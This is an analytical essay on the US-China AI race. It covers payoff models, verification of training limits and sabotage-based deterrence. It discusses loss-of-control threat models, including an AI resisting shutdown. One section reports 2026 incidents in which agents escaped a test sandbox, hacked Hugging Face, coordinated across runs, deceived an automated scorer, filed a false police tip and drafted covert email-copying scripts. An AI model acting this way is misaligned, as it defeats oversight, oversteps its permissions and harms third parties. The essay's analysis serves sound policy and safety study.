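If racing raised the chance of leading to only 65 per cent, racing wouldn't be worth the risk even if living under a rival were as bad as a catastrophe. But someone who thinks the risks are a tenth as large should race unless a rival's lead would be almost as good as leading. Someone who is sure the rival will race regardless should probably race too, because most of the danger would exist either way.

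People also disagree about r. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes the physicist Arthur Compton on the fear that the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere. He thought slavery under the Nazis was better than a chance of ending humanity. The Cold War slogan "better dead than red" expressed the opposite view. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a warning that similar thinking could make officials tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

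The value of r depends on what the leader can do with its lead. China has lived under an American lead in AI for years, and its government probably wouldn't consider that even half as bad as a catastrophe. It might see permanent military domination as that bad.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller version of this comparison for two countries that could develop superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans. In its model, racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. Both countries pause if they think a catastrophe would be terrible enough, and both race if they fear a rival's lead more, especially when they are close to level. In some cases between these, each would pause if it trusted the other to pause too.

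In other cases, the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake. Supporters of the regulation argument fear this outcome, and in the model it can happen without either country making a mistake. It becomes less likely as the winner's advantage shrinks. Roussel and colleagues derived the 15 per cent from surveys of experts, so it is a judgement rather than a measurement. Two members of the research team work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe.

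### How competition makes developers less careful

The examples so far take the risk of racing as given. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) tried to explain where it comes from. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has an ability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

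A team's own success is worth 1 to it and a disaster is worth 0. If another team succeeds, that is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At full enmity (e = 1) a team minds losing as much as it minds a disaster. The model then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| Situation | No team knows anyone's ability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
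|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, full enmity, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, half enmity, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, full enmity, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More rivals usually increase the danger because a team suffers from its own safety shortcuts only if it wins. With five teams, each is less likely to win and so less likely to suffer from cutting safety, but the shortcut improves its chances as much as before. Enmity also increases the danger, because a team that hates losing will risk more to win.

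More surprisingly, information about teams' abilities can make the race more dangerous. A team that knows nothing about anyone's ability, including its own, chooses a moderate level of safety. If all abilities are public, the leader knows how close the runner-up is and keeps only as much safety as its lead allows. Two rivals that know they are nearly level will both take large risks. In some cases, such as the third row of the table, public information is safer than private information, where each team knows only its own ability. Extra teams can also reduce the danger when information is private and ability matters a great deal, because the winner is then usually strong enough not to need shortcuts.

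The model doesn't include a government, but it can show what happens if a law binds only the leader. Suppose the leader's ability is 0.9, the follower's is 0.7, both sides know these figures and enmity is at its maximum. Without a law, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and wins, with an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If a law makes the leader adopt 0.5, the follower can win with a safety level just under 0.3, which lowers the chance of disaster to about 70 per cent. If the law requires only 0.3, the follower has to cut its safety level to just under 0.1 to win, and the chance of disaster rises to about 90 per cent. A law that bound both to 0.5 would keep the leader ahead and reduce the chance of disaster to 50 per cent.

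In this example, a weak rule for one country is worse than either no rule or a strict one. But a rule requiring 0.2 or less would not have put the leader at a disadvantage. Current American laws are probably like that, since they seem to cause delays of days or weeks and the lead is about seven months. America's advantage in chips also suggests that ability matters more than shortcuts, which makes outcomes in the model safer. The model is too simple to give realistic odds, but it explains why a close race between hostile rivals would be especially dangerous.

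### The Manhattan trap

In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China proposed a programme to build AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Katzke and Futerman argue that the reasons for racing to build AGI are also reasons not to race. They accept two assumptions that supporters of a race make, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about survival.

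On these assumptions, a rival that saw the United States approaching superintelligence would expect to lose its independence, and might attack American data centres first. The United States could avoid this danger if its rivals didn't understand what superintelligence meant, but then it would have no need to race them. It could try to keep the project secret, but a project that size would be hard to hide. Its rivals might also hold back because they expected to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody had time for safety. Better security would stop rivals from keeping up by stealing the work, but it would also give them more reason to attack.

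A country that avoided war would still have to control the AI it had built. Other countries could match gradual progress, so a decisive advantage would require a sudden leap in ability, which would leave little time to develop methods of control. A system able to defeat every other country's army could also defeat its owner's. Even if the system obeyed, the few people in charge of it would have enough power to overthrow their own democracy. If a country had a 90 per cent chance of avoiding each of these dangers, it would have only a 73 per cent chance of avoiding war, loss of control and the overthrow of its democracy altogether.

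Katzke and Futerman admit that racing can still be rational for a country acting alone. In their example, the United States thinks that it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that China has a 20 per cent chance of building it if the United States doesn't. If the United States considers Chinese domination as bad as losing control, it should build superintelligence.

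They argue that both countries would prefer joint restraint. They call this a trust dilemma, and illustrate it with a game in which each country scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. With these scores, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 per cent chance that the other will. If joint restraint scored only 3, that chance would have to be more than 50 per cent. Much therefore depends on how bad the dangers of racing are, which they assumed when they set the scores.

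The argument works best against people who expect AI to bring world domination. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to superintelligence from keeping a general technological lead, which they describe as the dominant aim in American politics. Vance and Lehane mostly argued for a general lead, so the argument doesn't apply to them. But if AI brings only ordinary economic and military gains, there is less reason to accept a catastrophic risk to stay ahead.

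### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that even if engineers could make AI do what its users intend, this would prevent only one kind of catastrophe, a takeover by disobedient AI. Supporters of racing often assume it would also make the winner safe. But people could still use obedient AI to seize power, or start a war to stop a rival from getting it. Rapid changes could make one social system after another break down. Companies and governments could also hand over more and more decisions to AI until people no longer had any real control.

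If each of these five dangers had an independent 3 per cent chance of happening, the total risk would be about 14 per cent, and removing the first would reduce it only to about 11.5 per cent. But the dangers may not be independent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that misuse may become more likely if AI proves easy to control.

Several of these dangers need political solutions, which take time because legislators have to debate and pass laws and rival governments have to negotiate. Racing shortens that time and encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder. If AI advances twice as fast, safety researchers also have half as long to study each generation of models before a stronger one replaces it. Many safety tests are useless unless somebody will stop development when a model fails.

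Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner would gain as much as supporters of racing hope. If AI improves in many small steps, a country might need to be 15 steps ahead, rather than one, to dominate its rivals. Theft and sabotage would make such a large lead hard to build. The gap between American and Chinese models has been small and unstable so far, which is consistent with these doubts.

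They sum up their case in payoff tables. At first, racing alone scores 4, joint restraint 3, a joint race 2 and holding back alone 0, so racing is always the better choice. They then lower the score for a joint race to 1 because of its dangers, and for racing alone to 3 because they doubt it would bring a decisive advantage. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But on these scores, racing still works as well as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. A country that couldn't influence its rival would still have no reason to hold back.

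Their case therefore depends on American restraint making the rival more likely to hold back. Suppose the rival has a 70 per cent chance of holding back if the United States does, but only a 30 per cent chance if the United States races. Restraint then scores 2.1 on average and racing 1.6. They argue that racing provokes rivals to race, and that deterrence and agreements could restrain them. They also note that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory, in which case a joint race would be worse than their tables show.

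### Being overtaken, war and loss of control

Rendall and colleagues name three dangers for a country that starts a race. The most obvious is that it might lose, since at most one country can win. If the United States provokes China into a race that China would not otherwise have joined, it could create the rival it fears.

Their second danger is war. Governments can count each other's missiles and aircraft by satellite, but they can't measure AI ability that way, so two governments might each believe they were stronger and risk a fight. Faster weapons leave less time to think in a crisis, and a weaker nuclear power might let AI make launch decisions. A government might also strike early if it feared AI would soon find its submarines.

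Rendall and colleagues also give reasons for doubt. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. They cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even from superintelligence. But governments have risked nuclear war to stop power shifting against them, as in the Cuban missile crisis, and an AI race would add to existing tension over Taiwan.

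The new danger is that people could lose control of AI systems. Developers reward a model for behaviour they want, but they can't easily tell why it behaves that way, so it may act differently in unfamiliar situations. Models can often distinguish tests from real use, which makes good test results less reassuring. A superintelligent system could harm people without hating them, by pursuing a goal that requires resources they need. It would also have a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it couldn't pursue its goal once it was off.

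*Against racing to AGI*, the paper on the triple risk, and the model by Roussel and colleagues share an author, Leonard Dung, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate groups would be.

### The case for a careful leader

The best argument for keeping a lead is that a careful leader may be safer than a careless one. Suppose a careful country would run a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe if it led, and a careless one would run a 20 per cent risk. If the careful country holds back and has a 60 per cent chance of leading, the total risk is 11 per cent. If it races, its chance of leading rises to 80 per cent. If haste also raises its own risk to 8 per cent, the total is 10.4 per cent, so racing makes everyone slightly safer. But if haste raises the careful country's risk to 10 per cent, the total is 12 per cent, and racing makes everyone less safe.

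Judging by their safety grades, the best American developers are somewhat more careful than Chinese ones. The difference is small, though, and a race could eliminate it.

A lead can also give a country more time. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader could give up part of it for extra safety work. A country seven months ahead could spend three months on safety and still be four months ahead. The racing model partly supports him, because in it a leader with a larger lead takes more precautions when abilities are public.

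Rendall and colleagues question whether the United States would use its lead this way, because they say the Trump administration has shown little concern for making superintelligence safe. They add that Aschenbrenner's plan depends on China not attacking before the United States succeeds and not resisting American terms afterwards, and that an American monopoly could produce a dictator in the United States. Aschenbrenner's argument is also a poor reason to oppose all safety rules. The lead improves safety only if developers give up some of it, and a safety rule that delays them by a few weeks is one way to do that.

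The leader's safety work could also protect other countries. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligent system, so a leader that found a reliable method of control would have good reason to share it.

Safety research may need frontier models, because studying weaker models may not show how stronger ones will behave, and strong models might be able to do some of the research. If so, slowing AI would also slow the work that makes it safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that racing leaves less time to study each generation of models. The lost time would matter less if developers expanded their safety research as fast as their other work, but a close race would discourage them from doing so.

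Researchers disagree about the size of the risk. In a 2023 survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording of the question, saw at least a 10 per cent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. But median estimates of the chance of extinction are often around 5 per cent. Experts in building AI are not necessarily good at predicting its social effects, and nobody can check such forecasts against past cases. The researcher Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be very confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

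Two people can accept the same calculation and reach opposite conclusions if one thinks racing adds 1 percentage point to the risk of catastrophe and the other thinks it adds 10. Uncertainty about the added risk is a reason to value cheap tests and reporting rules, since they could show which estimate is closer to the truth.

### AI agents acting without permission in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 provided new evidence about loss of control. In July, OpenAI was using an environment it believed was sealed to test how well its agents could hack. The agents found a way to communicate through an internal software service and used a flaw in it to reach the internet. They collected exposed passwords belonging to users of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and broke into parts of its systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI didn't notice until 19 July.

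AND Magazine's *Part 2*, a commentary on the incident, relays the findings of outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research. About 700 agents joined the attack. More than 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages, and some persuaded others to end their own runs to gather information for the group. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators reviewed, agents disguised the commands they were running to deceive the automated program that scored the test, not people.

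Other cases followed. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* reports that an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian national healthcare database while doing research. *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October that its agents had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, submitted a federal form against instructions, and used a flaw in a state website to get data without paying. In November OpenAI reported that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them.

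The computer scientist Stuart Russell called such events "significant loss of control" and said the agents in July had also taken over a large part of OpenAI's computing systems, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. A United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. In July OpenAI failed to constrain its agents for about a week, but regained control after it noticed them.

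OpenAI described the agents' actions as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the test. Security specialists quoted by ITPro similarly said that such incidents generally happen when a company gives an agent a goal, tools and access but doesn't watch it closely, and the agent takes any route that works. On this view, better monitoring and narrower access would prevent most incidents. But a much more capable agent would have more ways around those limits.

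The incidents show that agents can break rules, hide what they are doing and work together without anyone telling them to. They also show that a leading developer can miss this for days, which weakens the claim that the present leaders are careful enough. But they don't show that the agents wanted power for its own sake, could have resisted a determined shutdown or could have killed large numbers of people.

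The lack of a catastrophe so far also does not show that the risk is small. Even if the risk had been 10 per cent a year for the past four years, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe would have been 66 per cent. The July incident should raise estimates of how often agents will act outside their limits, but it is much weaker evidence of how often such behaviour would lead to disaster.

Small incidents can still reduce the value of a lead. Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) reported that no bank had yet suffered an incident of this kind, but that several had restricted their agents' access to passwords and critical systems and limited how long the agents could work. One source said the Hugging Face attack had made banks more hesitant to adopt the latest models.

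## Whether China would continue if the West slowed down

Supporters of the regulation argument usually assume that China would keep going if American developers slowed down. If so, American restraint would shrink the American lead without making the world much safer. China's decision would depend on what its government and companies want, how dangerous they think advanced AI is, and what they expect the Americans to do.

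### The choice as two games

Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to keep developing more powerful AI or hold back. A country scores 4 if it continues alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both continue and 1 if it holds back alone. The American score comes first in each cell.

| | China holds back | China continues |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| United States continues | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

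Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever China does, the United States scores one point more by continuing, and the same is true for China. Both therefore continue and score 2, although each would score 3 if both slowed down. A mutual promise to slow down wouldn't help unless somebody could enforce it, because each would gain by breaking it.

These scores do not include the risk of catastrophe. Suppose both governments believe there is a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe if either country continues and none if both hold back. If a catastrophe scores 0 for both, every score except the one for joint restraint falls by 40 per cent.

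| | China holds back | China continues |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| United States continues | 2.4, 0.6 | 1.2, 1.2 |

This is a stag hunt, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. The stag hunt is named after a story by Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. Each country now prefers to hold back if the other does, because its payoff is 3 rather than 2.4. If the other continues, it still prefers to continue, because its payoff is 1.2 rather than 0.6.

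With these scores, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt once the risk of catastrophe passes 25 per cent. If a catastrophe scored −10 rather than 0, the threshold would be just over 7 per cent.

Mistrust can still prevent restraint. If h is the risk of catastrophe and q is the chance that the other country holds back, holding back is the better choice only if

q > (1 − h) / 3h

If the risk is 30 per cent, a government has to be 78 per cent sure that its rival will also slow down. The required confidence falls to 50 per cent at a risk of 40 per cent, and to 22 per cent at a risk of 60 per cent.

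Joint restraint also requires the two governments to agree about the danger. If the United States put the risk at 40 per cent and China put it at 10 per cent, China would expect a payoff of 3.6 from continuing alone and only 3 from joint restraint, so it would continue. The United States would foresee this and continue too, despite its own fears.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three groups, whose members would fill in these tables differently. People who hold the dominance doctrine expect the first country with superintelligence to be able to disarm its rivals easily and keep control of its AI, so they would see a prisoner's dilemma with an enormous prize. People who hold the extinction doctrine expect AI to become just as powerful but don't expect anyone to control it, so they would see a stag hunt. People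 who hold the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much human work without bringing conquest or extinction, so they would see little reason either to stop or to panic about coming second.

### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, doubts that China is in such a race at all. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, he concludes that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expresses similar doubts in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which Rendall and colleagues also cite.

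Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons research. Much of the lobbying about a Chinese threat comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than the public does and can gain from policies meant to beat China. Chinese developers also habitually publish their models' weights, which gives their best work to their rivals and would make little sense in a race for world domination.

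But some Chinese companies say they aim to build artificial general intelligence. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in early 2025 that it was now the company's primary objective, as Amadori and colleagues note, and that September he called it only a step towards superintelligence. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had also described it as his company's goal. Such statements help companies attract investors and researchers, but Alibaba also promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years.

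The Chinese state supports the industry too. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China promised at least a trillion yuan of financing over five years for AI companies and their suppliers. This money and the national venture fund pay for chips, robots and applications as well as frontier models, so they are better evidence that Beijing wants a strong AI industry than that it wants superintelligence.

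China has also been reluctant to accept limits. In September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a "blueprint for action" on military AI in Seoul. China did not, even though it wasn't binding. Five months later, at the Paris summit, China signed a declaration on inclusive AI that the United States refused to sign, but the declaration set no limits on frontier models.

The public evidence mostly supports Ó hÉigeartaigh. It doesn't show the Chinese state staking everything on superintelligence, although it can't rule out a secret programme. But the argument that regulation would give China a lasting advantage only requires China to continue developing AI, even if it isn't racing. Chinese companies may keep improving their models to make money or keep up with competitors. Ó hÉigeartaigh also accepts that AI might one day let a leader hold its advantage indefinitely.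 Rendall and colleagues warn that China may start to race if it comes to believe that the United States is racing.

### What Chinese leaders say about the danger

In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, a body of the Communist Party's top leaders, that AI brought unprecedented risks and opportunities. He called for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. At the White House in September 2026 he said China and the United States had a responsibility to keep AI development under human control (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). He repeated the point to President Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to the Chinese state news agency's account in Rediff (*Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

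Chinese officials have been less welcoming when Americans propose slowing down. On 14 September a reporter asked foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun about such calls from American executives. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reports that he criticised fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition", and wanted open and inclusive development.

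A day later he was more conciliatory. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) quotes him as saying that countries should promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent AI "from getting out of control". He also announced version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which updates its classification of risks and recommends countermeasures. He did not say in either answer whether China would slow down if the United States did.

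These statements suggest that Chinese leaders take the danger seriously, but they don't show how large the leaders think it is. "Control" is also ambiguous when used by a government that makes chatbots refuse political questions. Xi may mean that people must be able to stop a dangerous system, that the party must be able to supervise its output, or both. So outsiders can't tell whether Beijing sees its choice as a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

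### Slowing down alone

China's response matters least if an American slowdown is shorter than America's lead, but American developers can't be sure how large that lead is. A two-month pause would use up less than a third of the average lead of seven months, but half of a four-month lead, the smallest Epoch AI has measured since 2023.

If American developers stopped for as long as 18 months and China kept its pace, China would take the lead after seven months and be 11 months ahead by the end. If a quarter of Chinese progress depended on copying American models, China would end up only six and a half months ahead. If American developers worked at half speed instead of stopping, their lead would last 14 months if China didn't depend on copying and about 19 months if it did.

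China's shortage of chips could make these estimates too high, because its developers would have to do more original research with less computing power. They would probably continue anyway, since a company that stopped would lose customers to dozens of Chinese competitors. But the government could order them all to stop, and it might be able to impose a pause faster than Congress could. Its crackdown on technology companies in 2020 showed how abruptly it can act.

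The United States could also make a pause conditional, for example by stopping certain training runs for six weeks and resuming them unless China did the same. If China refused, the United States would have lost six weeks and learned something about Chinese intentions. In a stag hunt, the pause might make China confident enough in American restraint to hold back too. In a prisoner's dilemma, China would use the six weeks to catch up, unless it valued the chance of further mutual pauses.

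### Proposals to slow down together

In 2026, people inside the AI industry began to call for slower AI development. Employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in July, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in September. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and then cooperating with other countries. He committed Anthropic to accepting the evaluators immediately, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

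Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicted that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months unless developers slowed down. Business Standard's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that he thought controlling the pace of AI development worldwide would require cooperation with China, but also wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. He warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. According to the Hong Kong news service etnet, he didn't want China to speed up while America slowed down.

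The state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". The newspaper had an interest in discrediting the chip controls, but Amodei was indeed asking China to cooperate in a plan designed to keep it behind. He would reply that the controls protect the lead that allows the West to slow down without being overtaken.

In the second table, joint restraint scores 3 for both countries, but a freeze would leave the United States ahead, so China might value joint restraint at only 2. It would then prefer to continue alone, which scores 2.4 even after accounting for a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe. The United States might have to offer China something in return for restraint, such as access to more chips or to the benefits of American models. Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were one of Xi's main requests in September.

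At the United Nations Security Council that month, Amodei suggested starting with smaller agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build systems to verify each other's promises, and after that a global alert system. Altman asked for fast, shared incident reports, and said OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again. Roytburg points out that well-funded companies could meet the testing and verification requirements most easily, so these proposals could also help OpenAI and Anthropic against smaller competitors.

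### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments held the first AI dialogue in this series in September, after the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the governments also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications.

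In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings and let the two countries compare methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). An alert channel could be valuable even without a slowdown. For example, if a Chinese AI agent escaped and attacked an American bank, a quick explanation might stop Washington from treating the accident as an act of war.

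Trump's position has been unclear. Before the September summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. On 19 November he told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but conceded that AI had "some bad elements", according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). A day later he announced in Washington that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details of what they would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

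He may mean that he will make deals with Xi but won't accept rules from an international body. Beijing prefers international bodies. Guo called the United Nations the main channel for governing AI, and Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reported that Xi had used the previous APEC summit to promote a new world organisation for AI cooperation. So the two governments disagree about where to negotiate as well as what to negotiate.

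The most specific result from Shenzhen concerned armed forces. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

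A commander could comply with the agreement by approving a machine's recommendations without reading them. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure might come to rely on such recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make. However, the agreement goes further than the one Xi made with President Biden in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

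None of this slows AI development. Bessent said the military agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. Four days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. Washington tightened its chip controls the next day. Trump and Xi are expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and may discuss AI again there.

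### What inspectors would have to observe

Rendall and colleagues see two obstacles to a joint slowdown. Each country would need a way to check that the other was complying, and both would have to accept the monitoring. Inspectors can look for the chips and electricity that a large training run needs, though they can't see researchers' ideas. Inspectors would have to know how many advanced chips each country has, which data centres hold them and what those chips are computing.

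New chips are the easiest to count, because only a few factories make them. Inspectors could record each chip as it leaves the factory and later check that it is where its owner says. Chips already sold would be much harder to account for. Epoch AI's lowest and highest estimates of the number smuggled into China by the end of 2025 differ by enough to fill 13 data centres with 100,000 H100s each. At the efficiency assumed earlier, one such data centre could do 10^26 calculations in about a month.

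A site with 100,000 H100 chips needs roughly 140 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment, which is as much as a small city. Satellites can spot a site that large, and analysts can estimate its power use from the cooling equipment on its roof. But a site with 10,000 chips would need only about 14 megawatts, as many ordinary data centres do. It could do the same calculations in less than ten months.

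Satellites also can't show whether chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training. The developer would keep a full account of the training run. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips and repeat short stretches of the training to check that the saved records matched the account.

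Inspectors wouldn't need to examine every chip. If a fraction f of the declared chips were breaking the rules and inspectors checked n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one would be

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1 per cent of declared chips were being used to cheat, checking 300 of them would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. But a government planning to cheat would use hidden chips, which these checks would not cover.

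Better training methods would make a training run easier to hide. If the computing power needed for a given result fell by two-thirds each year, a project that needed 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years and fewer than 4,000 in three. Developers might also split a run between several smaller sites. Reinforcement learning is harder to detect because a model spends much of that stage producing answers, which looks a lot like serving customers. A limit on training runs would therefore need frequent revision, and would eventually fail if dangerous models could run on ordinary hardware.

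Inspections could also expose secrets. A Chinese inspector in an American data centre might learn how to steal a model's weights, and an American inspector in China might find military work or a good target for an attack. Equipment that reports only whether a rule has been broken could reduce this problem, but both countries would have to trust that nobody had tampered with it.

Earlier arms treaties have a mixed record. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile bases and destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. But the Soviet Union also joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no inspections, and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Data centres are large enough for inspectors to count, as they did missiles, but a country could hide algorithms even more easily than biological weapons.

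Neither country has the institutions for such inspections yet. China's reviews cover public chatbots and exempt internal research. In the United States, companies that signed a voluntary accord with the White House agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Those auditors could gain useful experience, but nobody has asked them to enforce a limit on training or report to a foreign government.

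### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Governments that can't agree on restraint might still hold back out of fear of each other. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed a system called mutual assured AI malfunction. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the theory that nuclear powers don't attack each other because both would be destroyed.

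Under Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's proposal, a country that tried to gain control of the world through superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals could begin by spying on it, then secretly corrupt its training runs or damage its power supply, and finally bomb its data centres. Fear of this should discourage anyone from starting. Hendrycks and his co-authors thought such deterrence already existed to some extent, because data centres are hard to protect. They wanted governments to make it more stable by explaining in advance what would provoke each response and by building data centres away from cities.

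Deterrence could solve the problem in the first table, where continuing alone scores 4. If China expected the United States to sabotage any attempt to continue alone, that score might fall below the 3 for joint restraint, which would make joint restraint the better choice. Unlike a treaty, deterrence doesn't require either government to trust the other's promises.

A government can't use threats to stop a dangerous AI project it hasn't found, and it may not recognise when ordinary research becomes dangerous. OpenAI took about a week to notice that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, so a foreign intelligence service could easily miss a sudden advance in another country's laboratory. A government might also attack a harmless project by mistake.

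Sabotage might not work well enough either. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be sufficient, and they cite critics who doubt the whole proposal, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Developers can often restart a corrupted training run from a saved copy. A country that lost a data centre would still have its researchers and their methods, and it could rebuild somewhere more secure. It might also speed up its research to finish before the next attack.

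Bombing a data centre would do more damage, but China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. Suppose a Chinese project had a 30 per cent chance of giving China permanent domination, an American strike had a 50 per cent chance of stopping it, and the strike carried a 20 per cent risk of a war twice as bad as Chinese domination. If domination counts as a loss of 1, the strike would prevent an expected loss of 0.15 and cause one of 0.4, so an American threat to strike wouldn't be believable. If the project's chance of success rose to 90 per cent, the strike would prevent an expected loss of 0.45, slightly more than it caused. The threat would become believable only when the project was nearly finished, leaving little time to negotiate.

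Deterrence also does not prevent accidents in projects that neither country considers threatening enough to attack. According to VOA, Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. If he is right, it would matter little which country built one first, and a rival that waited for proof of danger before attacking might find the AI harder to stop than the government that built it.

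## What each outcome would mean for other countries

Nearly four-fifths of the world's people live outside the United States and China. They have little say over which country leads in AI, but their hospitals, schools and banks will use what the leaders sell or give away. Either country might build a lasting lead, or their suppliers might remain a few months apart, as they are now.

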